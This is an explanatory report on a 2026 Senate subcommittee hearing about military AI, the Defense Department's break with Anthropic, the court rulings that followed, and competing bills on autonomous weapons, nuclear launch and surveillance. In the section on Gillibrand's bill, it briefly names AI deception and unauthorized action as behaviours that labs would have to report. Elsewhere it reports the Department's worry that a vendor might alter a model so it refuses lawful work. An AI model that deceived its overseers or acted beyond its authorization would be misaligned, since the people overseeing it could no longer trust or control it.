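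In her next round of questions, she compared AI with nuclear weapons. The government had paid for and run the development of the atomic bomb, and Congress had then overseen the technology closely. She thought it was more important for Congress to provide "left and right limits" for AI because private companies were leading its development. She did not think a company should decide the rules. She also did not think China's behavior was a reason to have no rules, since the United States had begun arms control talks with the Soviet Union without trusting it. She was glad that President Trump and Xi Jinping appeared to have discussed some kind of AI guardrails at their summit.

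**Chip sales.** Slotkin said that, given the importance of winning, she could not understand two of the administration's decisions. The first was to let Nvidia sell China advanced chips, though not its best ones. Michael said the White House had sided with those in the technology industry who believed that selling chips two versions behind the best would keep Chinese developers working with American software and weaken China's incentive to build its own chip industry.

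Slotkin asked Michael what evidence he had that China would become dependent on these chips rather than copy them, since he had just told her how much American technology China stole. He answered that China could not copy them without the whole manufacturing chain, including the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the lithography machines used to print circuits. He added that the largest American data center had 250,000 chips and that the total under discussion for export to China was less than that. If correct, both points limit the harm from the sales, but neither is evidence that the sales would make China dependent.

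She later asked Michael whether he had made money on AI stocks while in charge of the Department's AI work. He said he had, because he had to sell any stocks that might pose a conflict, and that he no longer held any AI stock.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Slotkin also objected to the decision to remove Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In early 2026 the two sides disagreed over the terms of Anthropic's contract. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Department insisted on being free to use the models for "all lawful purposes".

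On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a supply chain risk designation, which lets the Department exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quoted his statement that no military contractor could do business with the company. The military got six months to phase Claude out. In Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's two exceptions narrow and said they did not concern "operational decision-making". The Department held that no vendor could put itself in the chain of command by restricting a lawful use.

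Slotkin argued at the hearing, mostly on practical grounds, that the Department was giving up access to whatever Anthropic invented next. All the services used the company's models, she said, and it had since developed Mythos, a model so good at cyberattacks that the company was testing it "like a weapon" before any general release. She did not argue that Anthropic should have won the dispute over terms. She agreed with Michael that companies should not write the rules, but disagreed with him about who should.

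Because this was a budget hearing, Slotkin asked the three services how much it would cost to remove Claude from their classified systems and what capability they would lose. None of them could tell her. Chris Manning said the Army was using some Anthropic products and was still finding out where. Tremper could not confirm whether the Navy used them in classified systems, and Wolfson said the Air Force was also still looking. All three promised to reply later. Slotkin said she wanted the figures before the committee marked up the NDAA.

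Gary Peters asked how the Department could take a leading company "off the table" when military cyber teams needed the best tools available. Michael said seven of eight companies had agreed to the Department's terms. He then read out the existing Anthropic contract's prohibitions on managing a battle, developing weapons, directing interceptions and targeting an adversary's military infrastructure.

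That list was much longer than the two exceptions Anthropic had defended in public. They may differ because Michael was reading from the old contract, while Amodei was talking about what the company wanted in a new one. Peters said that these limits had not been public and asked to see the contract. Michael said nondisclosure agreements prevented him from sharing it, but agreed to show it to Peters once the Department's lawyers had cleared it. Peters called this "a public commitment". Michael gave no date, and added that Anthropic could give its permission at any time.

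### Kelly's argument from the statute

Mark Kelly challenged the designation itself. He quoted section 3252 of Title 10, the law on military supply chains, which defines the risk as the possibility that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. American forces had used Claude against Iran since the strikes began on February 28, and the Department's chief information officer had testified on March 24 that they were still using it. Kelly asked why the Department would leave Claude with troops in combat for "one second longer" if it was a sabotage risk, and why it would use a law written for foreign spies against an American company if Claude was safe enough for combat.

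Anthropic had pointed to a similar contradiction in a March court filing. Michael answered that the Department had frozen the software by stopping all updates from Anthropic, and that the cloud provider hosting Claude had blocked access, so nobody could change the code during a battle. Kelly replied that the code must then have been safe on the day the Department froze it. Michael disagreed, saying that the limits in the company's terms could already be part of the code. He said that for now the Department was avoiding uses that might trigger them.

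This is a reasonable explanation of how the military could keep using Claude for a while, but it concerns refusals and contract limits more than sabotage. Michael added that Anthropic had asked whether the military had misused its software in the raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. He said this question, along with the written terms, had convinced the Department that the company was unreliable. Kelly took that as support for his view that the administration was punishing a company for asking questions.

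Michael also argued that the Department's terms could not be unreasonable because Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google had all accepted them. Under questioning, he acknowledged that all four had accepted after the break with Anthropic. Kelly suggested that they had seen what happened to a company that refused. Michael rejected this for all of them except possibly OpenAI, which he said had "tried to slide in". Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the blacklisting and then, under pressure from inside and outside the company, added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted.

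Neither man mentioned that Kelly's legal argument, that Congress was thinking of foreign adversaries, applied less easily to the designation still in force. The Department had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, and a California judge had blocked the one under section 3252 on March 26. The other rested on section 4713 of Title 41, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person".

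Ernst closed the hearing by criticizing the Department, which she said "should have had the foresight to really question what was in those contracts" when it negotiated with Anthropic. She did not say whether the designation was right. Her criticism could apply to two administrations, because the Department started using Claude under President Biden and gave Anthropic a new agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, two months after Michael's confirmation. Earlier, after Kelly's questions, she had pointed out that Michael already had other companies to fill the gap. Of the four senators who discussed Anthropic, she was the only one who did not object to its removal.

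### Where the dispute stands

The Department went ahead with the removal. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). This included all the work on the Maven Smart System, the successor to Project Maven. The Department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in Prensa Libre.

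Michael gave the reporters no cost figure. The services may have answered Slotkin privately, since written replies usually don't become public until the hearing record is printed.

The evidence on her other question, about capability, is thin. Michael said that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok faster than ChatGPT or Claude. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not run agents or work inside an email inbox, rather than the loss of Claude.

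The courts have split on the designation. In late August, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, ruled that the designation under section 3252 was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found the Department's justification weak, writing, "The record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). Her ruling was largely consistent with Kelly's view of the Department's motives.

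The case under section 4713 went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard oral argument on the same day as the subcommittee's hearing. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Michael had told Kelly something similar. The ruling lets the Department keep Anthropic out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, despite the company's victory in California.

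On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

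## The 2026 bills on human control of military AI

In the spring of 2026, three senators who had led the subcommittee each introduced a bill to keep people in control of military AI. Elissa Slotkin introduced hers on March 17. Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly introduced theirs in the first week of June, just before the Senate Armed Services Committee marked up the NDAA for fiscal 2027. The committee then put its own rules on the subject into the NDAA.

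Gillibrand's and Kelly's bills define an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way, as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Slotkin's bill uses the term without defining it, but refers to Directive 3000.09. A person may still have decided where and when to send such a weapon, and the main disagreement is over whether that decision is enough human control.

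### Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act

Slotkin introduced her bill less than three weeks after the Department of Defense broke with Anthropic. It covers the two uses that the company had wanted to rule out, and adds nuclear launch. The text, printed as the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), prohibits the Department from using AI:

- for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon";
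- to monitor, track, profile or target people or groups in the United States without an individualized legal basis, wherever the data came from;
- to apply lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

The secretary of defense could waive only the limit on lethal force. The secretary would have to make that decision personally, for up to a year at a time, and certify to Congress that extraordinary national security circumstances require the waiver. The secretary would also have to certify that the weapon is no more likely than trained human operators, doing the same job in the same conditions, to produce a result the commander did not intend. This test is demanding because the Department would need documented error rates for people as well as machines. But the secretary would have up to five days after issuing a waiver to notify Congress,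 which would get no vote on it.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's office described the bill as stricter than it is. In its announcement, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), the office said the bill would ban firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". The bill does not require anyone to authorize a particular strike. It takes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive and adds "and supervision", but defines neither. A commander who approves a mission and has someone watch the weapon might satisfy the bill.

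Neither the announcement nor the one-page summary, the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), mentions the waiver. The summary is closer than the announcement to the bill's text on lethal force. It describes people setting the "left and right parameters" for the use of force, which they could do before a mission starts. The bill's publicity refers to mass surveillance, but the text would also protect a single person from surveillance.

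### Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act

Gillibrand's bill is much longer and starts from a ban. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), the Department could not develop, buy, field or use an autonomous weapon, with four exceptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
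- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, under an operator's supervision, and that fire only at objects;
- the interception of surface-to-air missiles;
- non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that act on equipment without physical force.

Even for these, the secretary would have to certify to Congress, 30 days before fielding, that the weapon had passed a legal review and realistic testing.

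For any other autonomous weapon, the secretary would first need permission from Congress under Gillibrand's bill. Congress would grant it by passing a joint resolution naming the system and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. The bill provides a fast track for the resolution, with a 20-day limit in committee, 10 hours of Senate debate and no amendments. Slotkin's bill, by contrast, would let the secretary go ahead unless Congress passed a law to stop it.

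The bill prohibits using AI to select nuclear targets or carry out a launch, with no waiver. It also lists these uses among the "high-consequence" applications that need written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That looks like a drafting oversight, since those officials could not approve a banned use. For the other applications on the list, such as AI that recommends targets for lethal strikes, the Department would have to notify Congress 15 days before first use. In extraordinary circumstances, it could give notice up to 48 hours afterward.

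Gillibrand's bill forbids specific domestic surveillance practices, including tracking someone's movements, mapping their associations, giving them a risk score and keeping a dossier on them. It protects only "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, whereas Slotkin's bill covers anyone in the country. Gillibrand's bill makes exceptions for cybersecurity, for specific threats to troops or bases, and for people who consent. It also has an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorizes, but this appears at the end of the list of practices, and it is unclear whether it applies to all of them or only to the last.

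The bill would also require companies that supply frontier models to report problems to the Department. They would have 72 hours to report theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), foreign attempts to access the model, or tampering with its training data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior, such as deception or unauthorized action. The Department would then have seven days to tell Congress. Gillibrand has also worked with Republican Jim Banks of Indiana on a separate bill about AI contractors, which has a $100 million threshold and the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines.

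Gillibrand's publicity for the bill is mostly accurate. The Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use Of Artificial* (2026) accurately calls the nuclear rule an "absolute prohibition". It leaves out the route through Congress for other autonomous weapons, which the office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) explains. No other senator had joined the bill when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA.

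### Kelly's bill on design and testing

Kelly introduced his bill on June 4, according to PolicySoup's *S. 4682 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026), and worked on it with Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat from Virginia. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), deals with how the Department designs, tests and learns from autonomous weapons. It has no rule on nuclear weapons or domestic surveillance, and bans no type of weapon outright.

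Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, meaning that they understand the weapon, supervise it and can step in or stop it. The weapon would need a manual fallback for when an enemy jams or deceives it, and would have to record how it chose its targets.

These requirements are weaker than the bill's title suggests. They apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the bill requires supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design". The Department could argue that a drone built to fly without a radio link does not need a way for anyone to call it back.

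The testing rules are firmer, and the secretary could not waive them. The Department's director of operational test and evaluation, who checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, would have to certify any weapon able to choose and attack targets without supervision before the Department fielded it. Testers would have to attack the system with jamming and deception, and test it again after any significant software update.

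Kelly also proposed a central repository of incidents, modeled on aviation safety reporting. It would include near misses and cases in which a weapon picked the wrong target but did not fire. The Department would brief Congress on the results at least twice a year and, for six years, send regular reports on its autonomous weapons.

### What the committee adopted in June

The committee finished its markup on June 10 and approved the NDAA. The Washington Times (2026) reported the vote as 18 to 9. The bill's rules on autonomous weapons keep the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility". Liang (2026) explained in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and shut them down. The bill would write the Department's existing review process into law,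 set standards for testing and create an incident repository. It would also prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

Most of this came from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed, the committee's ranking member, introduced on June 8, two days before the markup ended. Republicans accepted it into the base text. The bill was easier for them to support than a ban would have been, because its first line of policy is that the Department should "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with continuous human oversight.

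Kelly has a strong claim to credit. The sentence on ultimate human responsibility in the committee's text matches his bill almost word for word, and the design requirements and the repository also come from his bill. The committee also included a proposal he wrote with Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, to study whether reliance on AI is eroding troops' essential skills.

Slotkin's contribution is harder to see. She said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, published the week before the markup, that she expected her bill to be in the base text, and she took this as a sign of agreement between the parties. Much of its substance was in the base text, but it came from the Coons–Reed bill. That bill has the same three prohibitions as hers, in the same order, and repeats her phrase "regardless of the origin of the data used". Her bill is almost three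 months older, so it is probably the source, unless both drew on an earlier draft.

The committee did not adopt her wording in full. The ban on lethal force quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) requires human judgment but leaves out "and supervision", which the committee covered in its design rules. The Coons–Reed bill also has no equivalent of her test against human error rates. Its surveillance rule is stricter than hers in that it requires a warrant, but it exempts anything done "in accordance with applicable provisions of law", which could leave the rule adding little to existing law.

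The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the NDAA lists the autonomous weapons rules under cybersecurity, data and AI, not under Emerging Threats and Capabilities. The Emerging Threats list includes smaller items on AI, such as briefings on detecting biological threats and on real-time audits, which is close to a subject Ernst raised in 2019.

The same NDAA would allow the Department to create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Combatant commands run military operations, usually for a region or a function such as cyber warfare, and this one would also train forces and write doctrine for uncrewed systems. A committee aide told Breaking Defense (2026) that it would have some authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment. Members considered creating a new military service instead. Staff called the committee's debate "very long, very spirited and very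 useful", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The bill permits the command but does not require it, according to the committee's summary, although Liang describes it as mandatory.

### A drone that chooses its own target

Suppose a commander sends out a drone to destroy any enemy armored vehicle it finds in a set area over the next two hours. The drone finds one, identifies it as hostile and strikes. An operator may be watching, but nobody approves that strike.

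| Rules | Could the Department use the drone? |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Yes, after senior officials review it, if they accept the commander's limits on area, time and target as enough human judgment. |
| Slotkin's bill | Probably, on the same reasoning, if someone supervises the drone. Otherwise the secretary could issue a waiver. |
| Gillibrand's bill | No, unless Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. |
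| Kelly's bill | Yes, if it meets the design rules. It would also need the test director's certificate if it can operate unsupervised. |
| Committee's NDAA text | Probably, after review and testing, if operators can supervise it and shut it down. |

Only Gillibrand's bill would clearly change the answer, and whether it does depends on how the commander gives the order. The bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that attacks a "specific target group" selected by an operator. If the commander selected a specific convoy and let the drone choose among its vehicles, the Department could argue that the drone was semi-autonomous and therefore legal.

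A drone that flew out of radio contact would be a harder case, because the Coons–Reed bill would generally require people to monitor autonomous weapons. The bill makes an exception for an unmonitored weapon that the secretary finds safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any one of them could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. That gives Congress more control than Slotkin's waiver does. The ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply, so the Department would have to argue that human judgment before launch was enough.

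### Nuclear launch and nuclear targeting

Banning AI from launching nuclear weapons is the least controversial of these ideas. Members of both parties proposed it in 2023, and the committee adopted it. The proposals differ on using AI for targeting. The committee's text and Slotkin's bill would allow an AI system to search satellite images for mobile missile launchers and recommend which ones to strike, with the president deciding whether to attack. Gillibrand's bill would prohibit using AI to select the targets, although it might still allow AI to find the launchers if people then chose among them.

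A president might have only minutes to decide whether to launch, with little chance to check the targets. A human decision to launch would then depend heavily on the software's choice of targets, which is a good reason to worry about AI in targeting as well. The case for allowing it is that AI might find launchers that people would miss, or notice an error in a plan.

The launch bans also differ. The committee's text covers the decision to launch, while Slotkin's and Gillibrand's cover its "execution". Read literally, the committee's version would allow software to carry out a launch the president had ordered, and the other two might not clearly stop AI from deciding to launch if people then carried out the decision. Slotkin's office describes her bill as protecting the president's decision, so she presumably meant to cover both.

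### Objections to the limits

The Department's public objections concern limits on military AI in general. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Department would choose models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Emil Michael gave more practical reasons at the subcommittee's May hearing, citing mine-destroying systems and space-based missile interceptors.

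Michael's examples are a bigger problem for Gillibrand's bill than for the others. Her exceptions for defending bases and crewed vehicles may not cover clearing a shipping lane or shooting down a missile over China. Slotkin's ban applies only to lethal force, so it would not normally cover a weapon that destroys a mine or a missile. The Coons–Reed bill exempts from its review supervised weapons that intercept urgent attacks, and Kelly's does not rule out interceptors as long as people supervise them. Gillibrand's bill handles such cases through the joint resolution, which could take weeks even on the fast track.

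Some senior administration and military officials share part of the senators' concern. Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said troops had to be very careful with AI and be confident that it would deliver violence only where they intended.

Other critics think the bills would prohibit too little. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, reported that experts warned workarounds could make Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills ineffective. The criticism is stronger against Slotkin's bill, because the secretary, acting alone, could waive its limit on lethal force. It also applies to the committee's text, which Bloomberg Law called a ban on "killer robots" in a headline. The text bans lethal force without "appropriate" human judgment, and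 the Department would largely decide what is appropriate.

Enforcement is another weak point. The Coons–Reed bill gives the main review to the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Michael, whose job includes getting new technology to troops quickly. The operational test office would check the weapons independently, but Liang notes that the Department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

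Slotkin has defended the limits as "reasonable and not overly dictatorial". A better defense is that the committee's text would make the present rules harder to undo. On June 5, President Trump ordered the Department to rewrite Directive 3000.09, a change Michael had already called for when Ernst asked about the directive in May. If Congress puts the review process and the testing standards into law, the Department cannot drop them in the rewrite. That protection is worth having even if the drone in the example stays legal. Officials could still read "appropriate" loosely, but the incident repository would give Congress some evidence of the results.

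### Where the NDAA stands

The House NDAA would have the Department update its policy on autonomous weapons and consider many of the same issues, but with fewer fixed requirements. The House Armed Services Committee's draft also includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

Some House members wanted more. Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, offered an amendment that resembled Slotkin's limit on lethal force and included a waiver, but it covered only offensive weapons. In July he joined Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs on a separate bill. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI weapons. Because of the "or", oversight without approval might be enough. For five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets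 against a source that did not use AI.

The full House had passed its NDAA by late July (Ioanes, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*, 2026). In the Senate, a motion to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on July 14, short of the 60 votes it needed, and Republican leaders tried again on July 27 (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version.

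As of early December 2026, it is unclear which AI provisions will survive. Incident reporting and some instruction on autonomous weapons policy have the best chance because both chambers' texts include them. The Senate committee's detailed design and testing requirements are more at risk because the House preferred to leave those choices to the Department.
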